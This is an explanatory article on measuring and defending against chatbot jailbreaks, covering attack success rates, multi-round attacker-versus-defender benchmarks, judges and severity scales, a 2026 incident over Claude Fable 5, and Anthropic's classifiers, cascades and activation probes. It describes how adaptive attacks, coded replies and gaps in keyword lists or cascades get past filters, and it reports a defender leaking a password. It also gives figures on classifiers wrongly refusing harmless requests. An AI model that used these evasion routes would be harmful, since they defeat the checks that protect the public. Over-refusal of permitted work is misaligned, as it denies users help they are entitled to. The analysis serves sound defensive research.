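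A list can also select texts for closer checking. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one this way to remove biological-weapons knowledge from a model's training data. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in without further checks. In the data for the last stage of training, the list alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents. A trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them, so only 4.96% were removed. Because the classifier read only flagged documents, it used less than 1% of the computation spent on training the model.

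This arrangement would be dangerous for screening a chatbot's prompts, because a jailbreak search is designed to evade the filter, which the people who wrote those documents weren't trying to do. If a provider sent only prompts with listed words to its classifier, a program that learned to avoid those words would get past the classifier too. A list that screens users' prompts should be able to block a prompt or send it for review, but never exempt it from other checks.

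A keyword list may add little to a good classifier. When Chen and colleagues ran their list of names alongside a trained classifier, it didn't consistently improve filtering, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of what the list did. But they were filtering documents that nobody had written to evade a filter, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit against known attack texts.

A short blacklist is worth keeping as one layer of defence if its entries are exact strings that rarely appear in harmless writing. Ordinary words with a dangerous sense make poor entries. A list containing "bomb" would block a chemistry student's question about a bomb calorimeter, which measures the heat of a reaction. Even the nearly perfect system that Hasan and colleagues describe flagged harmless prompts containing that term.

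## How is success measured, and when do the numbers mislead?

Two honest testers can get very different attack success rates for the same AI system, depending on which requests they choose, how many attempts they allow and who judges the answers. Even an accurate rate doesn't show how much harm a successful attack could do, so some testers also measure how much effort an attack takes or how harmful the resulting answers are.

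### Repeated attempts

By the formula in the first section, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. So a tester who makes 300 independent attempts without success can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But at a rate of 0.9%, most attackers who can send a few hundred prompts would still succeed.

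Published scores often cover only one attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026 it listed 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in a hundred attempts would be 76% for Astra and 99.7% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, so neither figure is a sound forecast.

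Some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, so an average success rate of 1% per attempt can mislead. It could mean that every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, or that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. With a hundred attempts per request, the attack success rate would be about 63% in the first case and still 1% in the second. A formula that assumes every attempt has the same chance of success would give 63% for both, which is too high for the second. Its estimate can also be too low when a search program learns from its failures.

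*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of this learning. Its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. Most involve prompt injection or leaks of confidential data rather than jailbreaks, but they raise the same measurement problem. In one scenario, the defending model decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and can read all the earlier responses, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles the attacker had won by each point.

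| Rounds counted | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that counted only the first round would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. Success rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computation. Opus looks slightly weaker than GPT-5.4 at ten rounds and slightly stronger at 15, though the difference at 15 is small enough to be due to chance.

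Across all three defenders, attackers won 0.3% of battles in the first round. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would have won about 4.7% of battles, but the attackers won 11.4%. Only three battles ended in the first round, so this comparison is weak evidence. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that attackers benefit from seeing their earlier attempts and the replies. In three scenarios, attackers with that history won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the history won none of 36.

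The success rate also depends on whether the defender can see earlier attempts. In another experiment, attackers won 57.4% of battles when the defender started afresh each round, but 31.5% when it could see the earlier rounds. Attackers won 14.8% when the researchers also rewrote their instructions to suit a continuing conversation. A test that keeps every attempt in one conversation can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who opens a new chat each time.

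### Which requests, and which attacker?

Average scores can hide the fact that models are weak in different scenarios. In one scenario, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. Jain and colleagues repeated this scenario with more battles, and attackers won 30 of 60 against Opus, six against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini. In the conference-paper scenario, attackers won none of 60 against Opus, one against GPT-5.4 and 26 against Gemini. A benchmark with more password scenarios and fewer conference-paper scenarios would make Opus look worse and Gemini look better.

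Averages can also mislead about defences. In an added paragraph, the researchers told the defender to distrust late additions that contradicted the main material. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. It fell to zero in two of them, but the paragraph made no difference in the password scenario, where attackers won 18 of 45 battles both with and without it.

Benchmark designers also choose how hard their tests are. Jain and colleagues screened candidate scenarios, aiming for ones in which the attacker would win 30% to 70% of the time when the same model played both sides. This helps a benchmark distinguish between models, because a scenario that every model passes or fails is little use for comparing them. But the average success rate then partly reflects the screening, so it is a poor estimate of how often such attacks would work on real products.

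The success rate depended on which model was attacking. Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, about three times GPT-5.4's 5.4% against the same defenders in the same scenarios. An attacking model may also refuse to write certain attacks, which makes the defender look safer than it is. Using all three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful prompts as using the best attacker alone, but took three times as many battles.

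A prompt that succeeds against one model may not work on another, or even on the same model twice. Researchers replayed 62 sequences of prompts that had worked. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the model each sequence had first beaten, and 11.8% of the time against the other two. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 usually beat Gemini too, but the reverse was rare. A model can therefore look safe merely because it was tested with attacks written for a different model.

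Some systems give harmful answers even without a jailbreak, and a single success rate doesn't separate these from answers that the jailbreak caused. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, therefore tests each system twice, first with 1,200 plain prompts and then with jailbreaks applied to them. An evaluator labels whether each answer violates the safety standard. The benchmark reports the difference between the two results, which MLCommons calls the "Resilience Gap".

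The gap between a system's rates of bad answers on plain and jailbroken prompts can also mislead when read alone. If one system gives bad answers to 1% of plain prompts and 21% of jailbroken ones, and another to 15% and 25%, the second has half the gap but does worse on both kinds of prompt.

### Who decides that an attack worked?

The crudest judge is a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any other answer as a successful jailbreak. It takes little compute and always scores the same answer the same way, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a user asks for a marmalade recipe from a chatbot that isn't allowed to discuss marmalade. The program would count a paragraph about toast as a jailbreak, and an apology followed by the recipe as a refusal.

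A model can refuse to reveal a secret and then leak it. In one of Jain and colleagues' battles, Opus said it couldn't share another user's password, then printed the password in an example. Their checker caught the leak because it searched for the secret outside the refusal. But in another scenario, the filter that identified refusals matched part of the protected email address, so it could hide a real leak.

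The researchers rescored the 945 battles to see how much the scoring rules affected the results. They counted 108 successes under their main rules and 152 when they searched the whole output for protected information. The second count fell to 141 when they excluded cases in which the defender might have approved code only because someone had already repaired it. The wider search raised the success rate against Opus from 7.9% to 15.2% and the rate against GPT-5.4 from 9.5% to 10.8%, so Opus went from having the lower rate to having the higher one.

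Some of the wider search's extra detections were cases where the defender repeated text the attacker had supplied, so the wider search isn't simply more accurate. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives a third set of results, from 8.3% to 19.0%, also for 945 battles. Differences of a few percentage points between models are very weak evidence.

Counts of successful attacks can include software crashes. In one competition, teams wrote attacking and defending programs around a single open-weight model. The original records counted 4,277 attacker wins, but in 838 of those the defender's software had failed.

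A model grader uses the request and the answer to classify whether the answer is harmful. Unlike a list of phrases, it can distinguish praise for something from instructions for making it. But its mistakes add up over a long search, because the program usually stops at the first apparent success. If a grader independently misclassifies 1% of failed attempts as successes, a search with 100 attempts per request would report a 63% success rate against a system that never gave a harmful answer. When a high success rate comes from a large query budget, the answers that the grader accepted need a second check.

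MLCommons also warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on particular kinds of attack. For example, if one answer in twenty were written in code, a judge that classified 98% of ordinary answers correctly but only half of the coded ones would still be 95.6% accurate overall. MLCommons recommends reporting a judge's performance separately for each family of attacks.

Rubrics make the standard for success more explicit. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each forbidden question, then check how many an answer met. A rubric for making marmalade, for example, might list the quantities, the boiling time and a way to tell when the mixture has set. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an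 answer from a model without safeguards. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

Half is a reasonable threshold, but not the only possible one. An answer that meets 40% of the criteria counts as a failed attack, even if it contains the one step the attacker didn't know. An answer can also count as a success because it meets most of the criteria, even if it includes an error that ruins the recipe.

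Human experts are best able to notice such an error, or to recognise that a short answer contains the crucial step. But they are slow and expensive, and few people are qualified to judge instructions for a biological weapon. They also can't settle a disagreement by carrying out the instructions. A practical compromise is for experts to review a sample of the grader's decisions, including some answers it rejected.

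### What a jailbreak costs the model

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer. Many jailbreaks make the model read or write in an unnatural way, which leaves it less able to solve the problem. For example, if the filters blocked marmalade recipes, a user might get past them by having the chatbot answer in riddles, but the recipe might then give the wrong amount of sugar.

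Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss with two jailbreak techniques that could get past an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. They applied the techniques to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one technique and 49% under the other.

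The loss is larger than it first appears, because guessing would get about 25% of these four-option questions right. The model normally scored 49 percentage points above guessing, and it kept about 15% of that advantage under the first technique and about half under the second. A malicious user who couldn't tell good answers from bad would have had trouble using the first technique at all.

This is good evidence that bypassing a filter is different from getting competent help, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks are generally harmless. The second technique reduced the model's ability much less than the first, and the researchers expect attackers to find others that preserve more of it. Multiple-choice science questions are also an imperfect substitute for the long, practical tasks that worry developers.

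### Measuring effort

If every system can be broken eventually, a test with no limit on effort will show a 100% attack success rate for all of them. Some testers therefore measure how much time or money a successful attack takes. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares models by the hours of expert work needed to jailbreak them, a measure used by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, estimates the dollar cost of a reliable jailbreak.

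Cunningham and colleagues recorded both hours and queries, and the two measures sometimes gave different results. Testers found about nine high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries in each of two versions of the defence, but those in one version took less time to find on average. This evidence is too weak to rank the two versions, because the comparison rests on only seven vulnerabilities, the testers reported their own hours, and the payments and questions changed between the two tests.

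The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the attacker. A jailbreak that takes a specialist ten hours to find could take a beginner months, or someone with a better search program ten minutes. These measures describe only the effort of finding a jailbreak, and once someone has found it, others may only have to copy it.

### How severe is a jailbreak?

A dispute over severity took Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable models, offline in June 2026. Anthropic had released it on June 9 along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

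On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

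Anthropic complied but disagreed with the reasoning. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later found in tests that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

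If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere, but the tests come from a company with a great deal at stake. Anthropic also reports that government researchers judged Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but safeguards can be strong in general and still have a serious flaw. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

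Anthropic's explanation separates jailbreaks by what they unlock. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then in the minor group. An ordinary attack success rate would count all three kinds equally as successes.

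Anthropic followed this with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- **Breadth:** on how many different offensive tasks does it work?
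- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and work does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

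Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same model behaviour scores zero today, because attackers can now find the flaw with any scanner.

This is a sensible way to estimate how much danger a jailbreak adds, but the baseline is debatable. As rival models improve, a dangerous output can score lower without becoming less dangerous. The baseline also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since a finding that other models can reproduce would score low or zero. The discoverability score is also unstable, because a jailbreak scores zero while a trusted researcher keeps it secret and the maximum once someone posts it online.

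0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a technique as more severe if it works on models from many vendors. But Anthropic's scale might give the same technique a low score for capability gain, because an attacker blocked by one model could get the same output from another.

Who does the scoring also matters. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, complains that developers dispute the severity of outsiders' findings and decide on their own when to fix them. A common scale would give both sides the same terms, but the developer could still dispute the score.

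In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a shared system for grading jailbreaks. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the grade depends on the capability a jailbreak adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's.

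### Harmless requests

The classifier that Anthropic trained to end the June dispute also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't give the rate of wrongly blocked requests alongside its 99% figure. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from blocking more requests of every kind.

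The Safety Index, launched in December 2026 by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, is designed to avoid this problem. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes tests that pair harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. It draws on four public evaluations and one of the firm's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used.

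Suppose a score is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one third on answering harmless ones. A useless model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. If the score counted only refusals of harmful requests, the first model would score 100 and the second would still score 90.

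The harmless requests in a test need to be similar to the harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot is supposed to refuse requests for marmalade recipes, but it refuses every question about oranges. It would do very well on a test where the harmless requests were all long division. Asking it how long an opened jar of marmalade keeps would show that it refuses harmless questions too.

In Jain and colleagues' competition, attack success against the teams' defences ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%, yet the median team passed 99.1% of harmless topics when allowed three attempts at each. The more secure defences were not noticeably less helpful. But the harmless topics came from different scenarios from the attacks, so a defence could have refused legitimate requests in the attacked scenarios without lowering its score.

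The Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This fairly simulates what a determined person could do with each, but it doesn't show how an open-weight model would perform inside a product with good filters.

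## Do trained classifiers do better?

A trained classifier can block a rewording that nobody has put on a list. In tests, the best classifiers have stopped most known jailbreaks and made new ones slow to find. Skilled testers have still found weaknesses in each version that Anthropic has described in detail, and each of those versions also blocks some harmless requests.

### How a classifier learns

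Training starts with examples that people or other models have labelled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The classifier reads an example and produces a probability *p* that it is harmful. A loss function then measures how far *p* is from the label. A common choice is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p* for a harmful example and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. If marmalade is forbidden and the example is a marmalade recipe, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program adjusts the classifier's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this over many examples.

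The classifier can generalise beyond the words in its examples because it usually starts as a general language model. Such a model has been trained on ordinary text in which "marmalade" and "orange preserve" appear in similar contexts, so it represents the two phrases similarly. An adjustment that raises the score of a request for one tends to raise the score of a request for the other. Harmless examples labelled 0, such as a question about getting marmalade out of a carpet, train the classifier not to give a high score for the word alone.

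Trained classifiers generalise least reliably to text unlike anything in their training data, so it makes sense for a search program to target such text.

### Choosing a threshold

The classifier blocks an exchange only if its score exceeds a threshold. The table gives invented results for a marmalade classifier that checks 100,000 exchanges, 100 of which actually seek a recipe.

| Threshold | Recipe requests missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
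|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches nine more recipe requests and blocks 4,800 more harmless exchanges. That might be reasonable if the recipes are for nerve agents, but not if they are for something harmless. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the classifier, for example with better training data or a larger model.

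Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Anthropic has sometimes accepted far more false positives than that. Its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 separate requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, low-risk work that both do, and benign tasks such as debugging. Anthropic wants to block the first two, but it also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk requests as a safety margin. It made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

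Anthropic went further in biology and launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block two months later. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, blocks on biology queries fell by about 85%. The company also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how much the classifier missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security.

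The best threshold also depends on what a flag triggers. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, which is less annoying for the user than a refusal. A flag that only selects a conversation for later review needn't affect the user. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Fable 5 assess its own conversations after each response. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A filter with that false positive rate would block about 100,000 of every 10 million harmless exchanges, so the rate is much easier to accept when flags only select conversations for review.

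### From written rules to training data

Real examples of people seeking help with chemical weapons are scarce, so Sharma and colleagues generated their own. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and allow. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. The harmful categories in the chemical-weapons version include obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless ones include school chemistry, cooking and how fireworks work.

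A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers removed accidental refusals and made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the text and by rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks. Finally, they added harmless queries from contractors.

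With this method, a developer can update the classifier fairly quickly by adding a category to the rules and generating new examples, rather than collecting them by hand. But the researchers warn that training on attacks that wouldn't have worked on an unguarded model can make a classifier worse.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and learns to block requests for coded replies that the output classifier couldn't decipher. The output classifier has to score unfinished answers, so its training loss sums the binary cross-entropy at every token. During training, the researchers gradually replace each token's score with the highest score so far. This matches deployment, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

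An output classifier could correctly identify a harmful answer but stop it too late. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. When the researchers cut each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, harmful information had already appeared in 1.17% of the attempts.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. It accepted 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those accepted took an active part. Participants had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

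None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model, and only nine contained answers to more than six at that standard. At the full detail of an unguarded model, no report had more than five answers, and the best participant had six across all their reports combined. Many of the high-scoring answers were also less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had exploited weaknesses in the grading, for example with very long answers.

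These are strong results, showing that a classifier can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but the prototype that achieved them refused about 44% of traffic from Claude's website.

The researchers then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts to measure how much each layer contributed. Most of the protection against these prompts came from the classifiers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%, probably because many participants had altered the questions so much that the answers no longer counted. The model's own safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier too brought it down to 0.5%.

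Sharma and colleagues also sketched how much partial success would help an attacker. Suppose the attacker completes each step of a process with a probability of 95% given full instructions and 50% given half the detail. With an unguarded model, the chance of finishing ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With the classifiers, the researchers used the results of their best participant, who got full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing ten steps is about 7%. For 20 steps, the figures are 36% and 0.5%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and doesn't let the attacker recover from a mistake by asking again, so it probably exaggerates how much the classifiers hinder a patient attacker.

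A second version was practical enough to use. It had smaller classifiers and more detailed rules about harmless content, and it covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also blocked over 95% of the attacks that changed the text in ways absent from the classifiers' training, which is good evidence that the classifiers had learned more than the text changes they were trained on. The evidence is weaker for the output classifier, because the researchers had withheld only kinds of prompt, not kinds of answer. They also suspect that the unfamiliar attacks made the model write odd answers that were easier to spot.

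In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get such a system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it says it wouldn't do in real use. Even so, people who could adapt their attacks beat the system in less than a week, although it had blocked over 95% of a fixed set of attacks.

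### Judging the answer with the question

The 2025 design had a structural weakness because it checked the question and the answer separately, with a different classifier for each. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks in which neither the question nor the answer looked harmful enough on its own to block.

Their 2026 successor therefore uses a single exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the response. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking as the model writes. It needed no special training, because the researchers found that their ordinary input classifiers also worked well when they read the whole exchange. But it runs a larger model on the output and uses about 50% more computation than the older design.

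To reduce the computation required, the researchers built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses on average about 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the computation of running the large classifier on every exchange. With other efficiency improvements, the cascade used less than a fifth of the original exchange classifier's computation.

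This also benefits users, because when the small classifier wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the larger one can clear it and the user may never notice. The developer can therefore set the small classifier to flag exchanges very readily without causing many refusals.

An attacker who gets past the small classifier in a cascade never faces the large one. Using a word list to decide which prompts get a closer check creates the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests. This is sensible, but it can't guarantee that the small classifier will flag a new kind of attack.

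### Reading the model's internal activity

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the protected model has already computed while processing the conversation. At each token, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀψₜ + *b*)

Here ψₜ is the list of the model's activations at token *t*, *W* is a list of weights of the same length, and *W*ᵀψₜ is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The number *b* shifts this sum up or down, and the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the result into a probability. Training sets *W* and *b* but does not change the protected model.

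If the activations are 2 and 1, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and *b* = −1, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. A real probe uses thousands of activations. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results when they joined activations from every layer of the model.

A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so the researchers average its scores over neighbouring tokens. Another problem is that each training label describes a whole exchange, not its parts. Suppose a chat about oranges ends in a forbidden marmalade recipe. Its label is 1, but its opening may be identical to that of an innocent chat labelled 0. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for that harmless opening. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to e^(*z̄*/τ), where *z̄* is the averaged score before σ converts it to a probability,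 and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1, a token with *z̄* = 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with *z̄* = −2. The opening then has little effect on training unless the probe already gives it a high score.

The probe takes very little computation to run. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

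On about 7,000 exchanges recorded in earlier human tests, the probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the exchanges were already recorded, so attackers could not adapt to the defences, and the researchers tuned the balance between the probe and the classifier on the same exchanges they used to measure success.

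Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. This is plausible, since a model has to represent a request in some form to answer it. But recorded attacks on other defences can't show whether Anthropic is right, because the attackers weren't trying to fool a probe.

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the larger classifier. The system decides those cases by weighting the probe's and classifier's scores roughly equally. It adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the practical version from 2025.

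### Four designs under attack

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack all four designs, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. For each design, the table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (jailbreaks that worked on more than five of the eight questions), the computation used and the share of real traffic refused.

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computation relative to older design | Traffic refused |
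|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older design's, but two vulnerabilities are very few to judge by. If the two designs were equally hard to break, and vulnerabilities turned up independently, testers would have found two or fewer in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The counts also give little evidence that the final version is harder to break than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they found one. The evidence for the fall in computation is much stronger.

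Testers found four jailbreaks for the older design that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the cascade.

According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find one therefore reflected its testers and their tools as well as the strength of the defence.

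Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is good evidence that the system holds up against skilled people with a financial incentive, but weaker evidence that it would hold up against the kind of expert who broke the cascade, particularly because testers sent the final version only about a third as many queries.

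### What refusals cost users

The practical 2025 version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 38,000 extra refusals per 10 million exchanges. The final 2026 version refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, or 5,000 per 10 million. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all refusals, even correct ones.

The number of correct refusals depends on how many exchanges are harmful. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million exchanges are harmful and the system refuses 900 of them. The other 4,100 refusals, about four in five, are then mistakes, even though the system wrongly refuses only about one harmless exchange in 2,400.

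The 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares rates that were measured differently. The 0.38% represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design and measured it on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of exchanges, or 7,300 in 10 million. The final version refused about a third fewer than that, but more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did.

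The false positive rate also depends heavily on the scope of the rules. The 0.38% was for rules about chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate on Claude's traffic was about 1.74%, or about 174,000 exchanges in 10 million.

The average false-positive rate over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and most people never ask a chatbot about reagents. A chemist could therefore be refused regularly while the overall rate stayed tiny. New threats can also push the rate back up. In June 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

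### Three kinds of filter compared

In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (October 2026), Tan, Hsu and colleagues compared trained filters with a simpler one. They ran four automated searches against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with 100 harmful requests and ten queries per request. The searches were PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo (which discovers and reuses attack strategies) and the researchers' own method.

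The simple defence was a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text. The researchers also tested Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, first on the prompts and then on the answers. The last defence was an output filter built on Jev, a model that gives probabilities as answers to set questions, such as whether a reply complies with a request. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence.

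| Defence | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | The researchers' own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 57% | 76% | 45% | 86% |
| Perplexity filter | 57% | 76% | 45% | 86% |
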